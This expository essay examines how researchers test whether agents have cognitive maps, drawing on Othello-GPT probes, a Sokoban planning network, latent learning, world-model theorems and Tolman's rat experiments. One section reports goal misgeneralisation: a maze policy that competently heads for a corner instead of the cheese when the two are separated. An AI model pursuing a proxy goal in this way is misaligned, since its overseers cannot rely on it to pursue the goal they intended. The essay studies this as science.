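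When an agent fails from C, the two tools can give three main results. If a decoder can't find B's location in the agent's activity, the agent may lack the information, or the decoder may have been designed for the wrong form of it. If a decoder finds the location and changing that information redirects the agent, then the agent uses it, and the failure comes from an error in the information or in a later step. If a decoder finds the location but changing that information has no effect, the agent may, like the rats on day 16, have the right information while something else controls its behavior.

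### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of both tools is on a network that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from legal games. The lists only named squares, so the model never received a board or the rules. After the model had trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction for the next move was almost always legal.

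The team then trained decoders to identify each square as empty, black or white from the model's activity. The decoders were wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter when the activity came from an untrained model. Next, the researchers altered the activity until the decoder classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained about 2.7 errors on average without this intervention and about 0.1 with it. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

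These decoders were small neural networks. Simpler linear decoders, which only add up weighted activity, had done badly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that linear decoders work very well if they classify discs as "my disc" and "the opponent's disc" instead of black and white. Storing the board this way is more convenient because the model predicts moves for both players in turn. So when a decoder fails, the model may still have a simple record of the board, and the researchers may just have chosen the wrong categories.

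Critics accept that the board can be decoded but question whether Othello-GPT has a single model of the game. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager argued that it works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, one rule might be that if someone has just played on a certain square and the next two squares in the row are occupied, the nearer one now belongs to that player. Othello-GPT seems to have learned something like a long list of these special cases, whereas a programmer would write a single rule for flipping discs and apply it everywhere.

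The intervention result still holds, because the model has a record of the board and uses it to predict moves, however it arrives at that record. But this reply changes what to expect when the model fails. A single general rule should work equally well anywhere on the board, while a collection of local rules can be right almost everywhere and wrong where no rule applies or two rules conflict. If the model uses local rules, one failure would reveal a gap in them but provide little evidence about positions that other rules cover.

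The same could be true of an agent in a maze. An agent with many local rules may fail from C and succeed from a start two squares away, so the result from a single new start can be misleading in either direction. If the agent is tested from many starts and its failures cluster in a few places, it probably has patchy knowledge of the layout. If it fails from everywhere except A, a missing map or a dominant habit is more likely.

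### A network that plans its moves in Sokoban

An Othello model only predicts moves, but an agent in a displacement test also has to choose a series of them, so a study of an agent that solves puzzles is more relevant. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each box stands on a target. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a recurrent network with 1.29 million weights that had learned from rewards alone on 900,000 levels, each ten squares by ten with four boxes.

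The researchers trained linear decoders to read the network's future moves, square by square. One predicted which way the agent would leave each square on its next visit, if it was going to visit at all. Another did the same for boxes. The team scored each decoder by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the decoder's positive predictions that were right and $R$ is the share of the true cases that it found.

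To intervene, they made the smallest change to the activity that would make the decoder predict a different move. If $h$ is the activity at a square, $p$ is the decoder's list of weights for the new move and $\alpha$ is the score that the move should reach, the altered activity is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

If the score $h\cdot p$ is below $\alpha$, the edit raises it to exactly $\alpha$. Otherwise the score stays the same. The table shows how well the team could decode each kind of information and how often the agent then followed an edit.

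| What the decoder predicted | Decoding score ($F_1$) | Followed the edit, average | Followed the edit, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box directions are part of a plan that the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that edits failed when they would have pushed a box into an obviously hopeless position, such as against a wall with no target. To allow for this, the best-case column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. Three attempts give more chances to succeed than one, so the fair figure is probably between the two columns.

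The network stores the agent's own future path, but this path apparently affects moves only when the plan for the boxes leaves the agent a choice of where to walk, which it normally doesn't. In ordinary levels, editing the stored path changed only 7% of moves. The team then built a level with a single box and two equally good ways of walking to it, and editing the path on the first step decided which way the agent went. Testing only ordinary levels would have missed this effect. Similarly, the rats' place memory on day 16 had no visible effect until something removed its competitor.

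An edit can also fail for technical reasons. If the team set $\alpha$ too low, the edit did not change the agent's behavior, and if they set it too high, the agent began to move at random. A failed intervention, like a failed probe trial, is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

### Too little time, or the wrong output

The same Sokoban network failed some levels because it had to move too soon. When the researchers made it stand still for the first six steps, which gave it more time to process the level, it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. The gain was larger on levels with long solutions.

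The network also gained time on its own by sometimes walking in a small circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduced its reward. Most of these circles came in the first five steps, and the six idle steps removed about three-quarters of those. When the team replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the network usually did exactly what it would have done after the circle.

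The worked example on the five-by-five grid counts a run as a success only if the agent takes the shortest route, so an agent that paced in a circle before heading straight for B would fail. The experimenter can repeat the probe with some idle steps at the start. If the agent then does much better, it had the information it needed in the first probe but lacked enough time to use it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found an ability that the network's design had blocked. Its last layers could accept only a ten-by-ten grid, so it couldn't play larger levels. The team bypassed those layers by using a simple formula with seven adjustable numbers to read the next move from the earlier layers. The altered network solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger than ten squares in both directions, many of them with more than four boxes. It took 128 idle steps before solving one of them. A success rate of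 12% is low, but these puzzles are much harder than the training levels. Seven numbers can't contain a method for solving them, so the ability must have been in the earlier layers.

The team considers the evidence conclusive that the network represents and uses a plan. They are less sure that it searches, in the sense of comparing several possible plans, because they never found two plans in its activity at once or any record of how good a plan was.

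### Information that training never put to use

In the Sokoban network, the information was active while the agent played. A network can also have information in its weights that never becomes active when it would help. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that this is a general weakness of trained networks. They take the name from the rat experiments. Their simplest demonstration uses secret codes.

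The team invented many codebooks, each with a name and its own way of replacing 40 input symbols with others. Some training documents gave a codebook's full definition, and others used it to encode a message. For certain codebooks, some symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. After training, the language model could recite a codebook's definition when given its name. It could also encode messages with the unused symbols if the prompt included the definition. But when the prompt gave only the name, it encoded almost none of those messages correctly.

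This is an especially clear case because the model had both the information and the skill to apply it, but didn't combine them. The same thing happened with facts. A model that had learned "X contains Y" usually couldn't answer the reverse question about Y, but it answered easily when the original sentence was in its context.

The researchers fixed this by adding the relevant training document to the context, usually mixed with irrelevant ones, and the model then did very well on both tasks. They call this oracle retrieval because they chose the right document themselves, leaving aside the hard problem of how a model would find it. Irrelevant documents alone helped little. The model also needed training in how to use information in its context. When the researchers removed the training documents that showed a definition and its use together, retrieval raised accuracy to only about 6% on the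 unused symbols and about 12% on reversed facts.

Their maze experiment is closer to Tolman's. The agent could see a five-by-five area of squares as it moved through fixed mazes, each containing 20 objects. During training, 15 of the objects in each maze served as goals. The agent passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. Lampinen and colleagues then gave it two tests. The first was a displacement test, in which the agent had to reach a familiar goal from a place where it had never started. In the second, it had to reach one of the five objects that had never been a goal.

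The agents did much better on the first test than on the second, whether they had learned from rewards or by imitating perfect routes. Agents with retrieval reached the unused objects significantly more often than agents without it, but still far less often than they reached the familiar ones. Agents without retrieval sometimes reached the unused objects too, because an agent can come across an object while exploring.

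It is less certain that these agents had the information in their weights. The codebook model could recite the information it failed to use, but the team reports no similar test of whether an agent could recall where the five objects were. Training forced the agents to reconstruct what they saw, so they couldn't ignore the objects, but reproducing a view is easier than remembering where in the maze it belongs. Because retrieval brings back the original experience, its success shows that the experience contained useful information, but not necessarily that the weights had kept it.

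With a language model, an experimenter can check whether the agent lacks a map or has one it did not use. If the model fails to give a route from C through a layout it saw in training, the experimenter can ask it, in a separate conversation, to list the connections between places, then put that list into a fresh prompt and ask for the route again. If the list is correct and the model now finds the way, it had learned the layout but failed to use it. If the list includes many doors that don't exist, the model probably failed the first time because of a gap in what it had learned.

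## When the agent succeeds: how much of a world model that shows

In the five-by-five grid, four kinds of agent could run straight from C to B, but only one of them planned. Adding more start points is less helpful than one might expect for telling that kind apart from the other three.

Suppose an agent on the grid always goes up to the top row and then along it to B. It takes a shortest route from each of the 24 other squares. Below the top row, there are 16 places where a wall could separate two neighbouring columns, and the agent never crosses any of them. Its policy therefore works equally well in all $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible layouts of these walls. Someone who tests the agent from every square will see 24 successes but won't know which layout it has learned, if any.

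A second goal would narrow this down. If the agent can also get from C to the middle of the bottom row, going directly when the way is open and over the top when it is blocked, it must have some information about the walls in between. With enough goals, an experimenter could work out the whole layout from the agent's choices.

### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to learn one. This result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations because the world can serve as its own best model.

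The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent always observes the current state. The probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other through some sequence of actions.

A simple goal is to be in one of a set of acceptable situations now, at the next step, or eventually. A situation can include the agent's action as well as the state. Simple goals can form a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and the agent may have a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

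The agent's policy takes a goal of this kind as input and involves no randomness. It doesn't have to be perfect. But for every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less, and every possible starting state $s_0$, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best achievable chance:

$$P(\psi \mid \pi, s_0) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi', s_0)$$

Richens and colleagues call this a regret bound. The number $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible policy. If the best possible robot would succeed 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this robot must succeed at least 45% of the time.

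They define a world model as an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of the transition probabilities with a limited error. For any $n$ greater than 1, they prove that the policy alone determines such an estimate, with

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The maximum error shrinks as the agent gets better or can handle deeper goals. For a transition with a probability of 0.8, the error is at most 0.13 for a perfect agent at depth 21. It is at most 0.018 for an agent that succeeds half as often as possible at depth 2,001. For a rare transition, the maximum error can be larger than the probability itself, so the agent doesn't need to have learned about events that almost never happen.

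### Extracting the model with either-or questions

The proof is a method for extracting the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose the floor of the grid is slippery at C, so that going left from there works with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The experimenter wants to find this number but can observe only what the agent chooses. The agent stands at A, and its goal is to do either of the following:

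- go up first, then try to go left from C ten times and succeed at most $k$ times
- go right first, then try to go left from C ten times and succeed more than $k$ times

The first move only commits the agent to one of the options. The agent can take any amount of time to reach C and to return there after each attempt, so the best achievable chance for each option depends only on the number of successes in ten attempts, which follows a binomial distribution.

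| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Right |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Right |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Up |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Up |

As the experimenter raises $k$ from zero, a perfect agent goes right until $k$ reaches 8 and then goes up. It switches at the median number of successes, so the experimenter estimates the probability as 8/10. An agent with half the best possible success rate could switch at 8 or 9, but any other switching point would break the regret bound. With $m$ attempts, the goal has a depth of $2m+1$, and more attempts give a finer estimate. The experimenter can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole transition function.

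When every move either always works or never does, as in the ordinary grid, one question per move is enough. To find out whether a wall blocks the way left from C, the experimenter gives the agent two options. It can go up first and later move left from C, or go right first and later bump into a wall there. Only one of these is possible. Sixteen such questions would identify the right layout out of the 65,536.

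Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent learned a transition model from a random walk and planned with it, but the method used only the agent's choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | Agents trained on 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
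|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked fairly well. Using deeper goals eventually stopped reducing the error, presumably because the remaining error was about as large as the error in the agents' own models. These agents had a world model by design, so the experiment is evidence that the questions can recover a model an agent already has. For agents without a built-in model, the argument depends on the theorem, which applies only if they meet its conditions.

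### Why one goal is not enough

The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method can give one. To be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next move, an agent only needs to have learned which action gives the best chance of achieving each goal, not how good that chance is. It will go up to reach a certain square if going up works 90% of the time and nothing else works at all, but also if going up works 2% of the time and every other action works 1% of the time. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any transition probability between 0 and 1.

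An agent in a displacement test has to look further ahead than this, but it has only one goal. The theorem's premise covers every goal up to a certain depth, including odd ones that nobody would think to train, such as failing at something exactly three times. You can't give that instruction to a rat, or to a network that learned to reach B and takes no goal as input. A language model can take such instructions, so it would be a more natural subject for either-or questions.

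The premise also covers every possible start, but the proof works even if every question is asked from the same start. So an agent needs a model because its goals vary, not because its starts do. An experimenter with time for 100 more probe trials will usually learn more by varying the goal than by varying the start.

An agent must learn still more to cope with changes in its environment. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result by Richens and Tom Everitt showing that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. Suppose a light always comes on when a door opens. An agent can pursue any goal in this building if it can predict that the two go together. But to adapt when someone disconnects the light, it also needs to have learned which one causes the other.

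### Random agents and hidden states

Many agents choose partly at random, and few can observe everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases. With a random agent, the experimenter looks at how probable each first move is. This works only if $\delta$ is below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or question is already at least half as successful as possible, and its choices reveal nothing. For a transition with probability $p$ and $m$ attempts, the error is at most

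$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{m}\,L} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

As $\delta$ approaches 1/2, $L$ grows without limit and the estimate becomes useless.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough for an agent that doesn't choose at random. With ten attempts, the original question covers all 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure, while each of his questions offers only two, such as succeeding three times in a row or failing five times in a row.

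The extension to hidden states holds even in a world where every state looks the same and the agent can never tell where it is, a strange consequence that Cifuentes points out himself. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Since it has unlimited time, it can wander at random until it tries the right action in the right place. It only has to get the first move right, which requires knowing the odds but not how to reach the goal. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow. It would certainly fail if the goals described what the agent observes, because an agent in a world where everything looks the same could then be perfect without any information about transitions.

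So the questions in the proof hardly test navigation. An agent could answer all of them correctly and still wander for hours before reaching C, failing any displacement test that counts its steps.

### A mouse that heads for the corner

Few experimenters will ask an agent thousands of either-or questions, but moving the goal is easy and can by itself change the conclusion. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network with 3.5 million weights to guide a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese in 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The mouse always started at the bottom left, with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. At each step the network received an image of the whole maze.

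*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested a network that steers a mouse through mazes, with the cheese moved from its usual place in the top right corner. In the 5,239 mazes examined, the routes to the cheese and to that corner diverged at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of them. In others it headed competently towards the corner, and in some it reached neither. Researchers call heading for the corner goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If a tester had moved only the mouse and left the cheese in its usual corner, the network might well have seemed to find cheese reliably.

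A statistical model using three distances predicted the mouse's choice correctly in 82% of cases, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese. The distances were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese measured both in steps and in a straight line. A planner looking for the shortest route would go by the number of steps, so it would be no more drawn to cheese that was close but behind a wall. The straight-line distance from the fork still seemed to affect the mouse's choice, although the evidence for this is weaker than for the other two distances. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, and that the surroundings determine which one it pursues.

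They also looked for activity inside the network that tracks the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers whose positions roughly correspond to positions in the maze. In 11 of the channels, the high numbers followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the most likely move changed in 11%. The channels therefore carry mainly the location of the cheese and a little other information.

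Changing a single number was often enough to redirect the mouse. The researchers set one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value, and the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching place in the maze. To measure this control, they took the direct path to the target and averaged the probabilities of its $n$ moves:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. Targets far from the route between the start and the top right corner were harder to reach.

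Another edit used the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Not every network tracks its goals this way. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of a maze agent with several targets, found that the agent selected among them mainly by marking regions of the maze and did not develop specialised channels.

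The network coped with a huge variety of mazes, so it wasn't repeating a habit learned in one of them. The edits are good evidence that it represents and uses the position of the cheese. But they don't test whether it represents what a move leads to, so they leave open whether it searches for a route or has learned a very general set of responses to pictures of mazes. In a displacement test, success from C leaves a similar doubt about what the agent was heading for. The experimenter can reduce this doubt by moving whatever makes B rewarding and checking whether the agent follows it.

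### Is a map a way of behaving?

Even if an agent passes all these tests, with new starts, new goals and new walls, people disagree about whether passing them amounts to having a map or is only good evidence of one.

On the dispositional view, having a map means behaving flexibly under a stated range of changes. The second definition of an expectation from 1946 is of this kind. If an agent has the right dispositions, there is no further fact about whether it has a map. This view lets us ask the same question about a rat, a bee and a neural network, which have very little in common internally. It also fits what people usually want to know. The owner of a warehouse robot needs to know what it will do when someone moves the shelves, and doesn't much care where it stores its floor plan. The view doesn't make it too easy to count as having a map, as long as the range of changes is demanding. Richens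 and colleagues note that one can attribute beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random, but such an agent would soon fail the tests.

On the representational view, a map is an internal structure that produces flexible behaviour. Saying that a rat has a map is meant to explain why it turns left from C, but it explains nothing if having a map just means turning left in such situations. An experimenter can also test only a few of the possible changes, and it is hard to see why an agent should succeed at the rest unless something inside it produces the successes. Finally, two agents can behave alike and still differ in what they have learned. Packard and McGaugh's well-trained rats, for instance, behaved as if they had no place memory until an anaesthetic suppressed their habit.

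A defender of the dispositional view can answer that these rats were disposed to go to the right place under anaesthetic, and add the injection to the list of changes. This seems fair, but the list then includes events inside the brain, which leaves the two sides little to disagree about in this case.

The two views disagree more clearly about an agent that passes every test by looking up the answer in an enormous table. On the dispositional view it has a map, and on the representational view it probably doesn't. The theorem doesn't settle this, because a complete table of moves for every goal and history would satisfy its premise as well as a planner would. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one, for example to plan.

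The size of the table is a better argument for internal structure. Cifuentes gives a formula for how the number of possible goals grows with depth. For the five-by-five grid and a depth of three, the number has more than $10^{89}$ digits. No agent could store an answer for each goal, so an agent that could handle any goal would have to work out its answers from something much smaller. A table that covered only the questions in the proof could be small, but it would amount to a copy of the transition function.

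### What Tolman meant by a map

Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that most psychologists and philosophers today misread Tolman when they count him as an early champion of the representational view. On this reading, Tolman's map was a metaphor for the causes between a stimulus and a response, and sometimes an actual diagram of them. Tolman wanted to show that psychology could study these causes without reducing them to nerves and muscles, as he thought Hull had done. This was a dispute among behaviourists, and neither side had to believe in inner maps.

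Delmore's best evidence is what Tolman wrote afterwards. Tolman hardly mentioned maps again in the last 12 years of his career. In 1959 he described his concepts, including expectancies and representations, as "merely an aid to thinking" that helped him predict behaviour. The 1948 paper also began as a lecture for a general audience, an odd place to announce a new theory of the mind, and Tolman ended it by describing narrow maps as a cause of racism and war. Early readers didn't find a theory of inner maps in it either. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl complained in 1954 about metaphors that covered gaps in the theory. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, whose 1978 book did place a map in the brain, thought Tolman had not meant his map that way.

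The paper itself is harder to reconcile with this reading, because Tolman wrote there that something like a field map "gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore treats this as loose imagery borrowed from the diagrams of Gestalt psychology. That is possible, but a reader in 1948 could reasonably have taken it literally, as Tolman's biographer David Carroll does.

Delmore also argues that inner maps were never needed to explain the experiments, citing the familiar objection about the lamp in the sunburst maze. His conclusion doesn't depend on that objection, which later experiments weakened. If Delmore is right about Tolman, Tolman would have agreed that a rat that turns left from C has a cognitive map, without claiming anything about what that involves inside the rat.

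### Who reads the map?

In *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, Guest and Martin (2025) object to the way scientists use inner maps as explanations. The title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who said that a recipe for cake can't list a cake among the ingredients, not even a small one. If an animal finds its way because it has a map in its head, something in the head has to read the map. But a reader that can find its way with a map already has the ability that needed explaining, and it would need a smaller reader of its own, and so on.

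Guest and Martin think scientists usually stop this regress without noticing, by reading the map themselves. A researcher decides which landmarks matter, finds patterns in brain activity that correlate with them, and calls the patterns a map. But the connection between a pattern and a minaret or a palm tree is made by the researcher, and nobody has shown how the brain uses it. Guest and Martin distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the part that does the computing, from its content, which they regard as a useful gloss that plays no part in the computing. They prefer to treat "cognitive map" as the name of an ability that still needs an explanation.

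The regress can be avoided. For the planner on the five-by-five grid, the map is its list of moves and the reader is its search procedure. The procedure can't produce a route without the list, so the explanation ends there. An explanation that uses a map is sound if it includes a reader simpler than the ability being explained. Guest and Martin's objection applies to explanations that leave the reader out, and many do. Mini and colleagues can steer their mouse by editing a channel, which shows more than a correlation, but they don't trace how the later layers turn a high number in that channel into a left turn.

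A harder worry to dismiss is that the researcher may supply part of the map, as happened when the decoder added corridor walls. Richens and colleagues raise the same problem about decoders and avoid it by using only the agent's choices. But someone must still list the states and actions and phrase every question in those terms, and the agent may divide up its world differently. Xu and colleagues, for example, listed several starting points, but their mice behaved as if there were only one.
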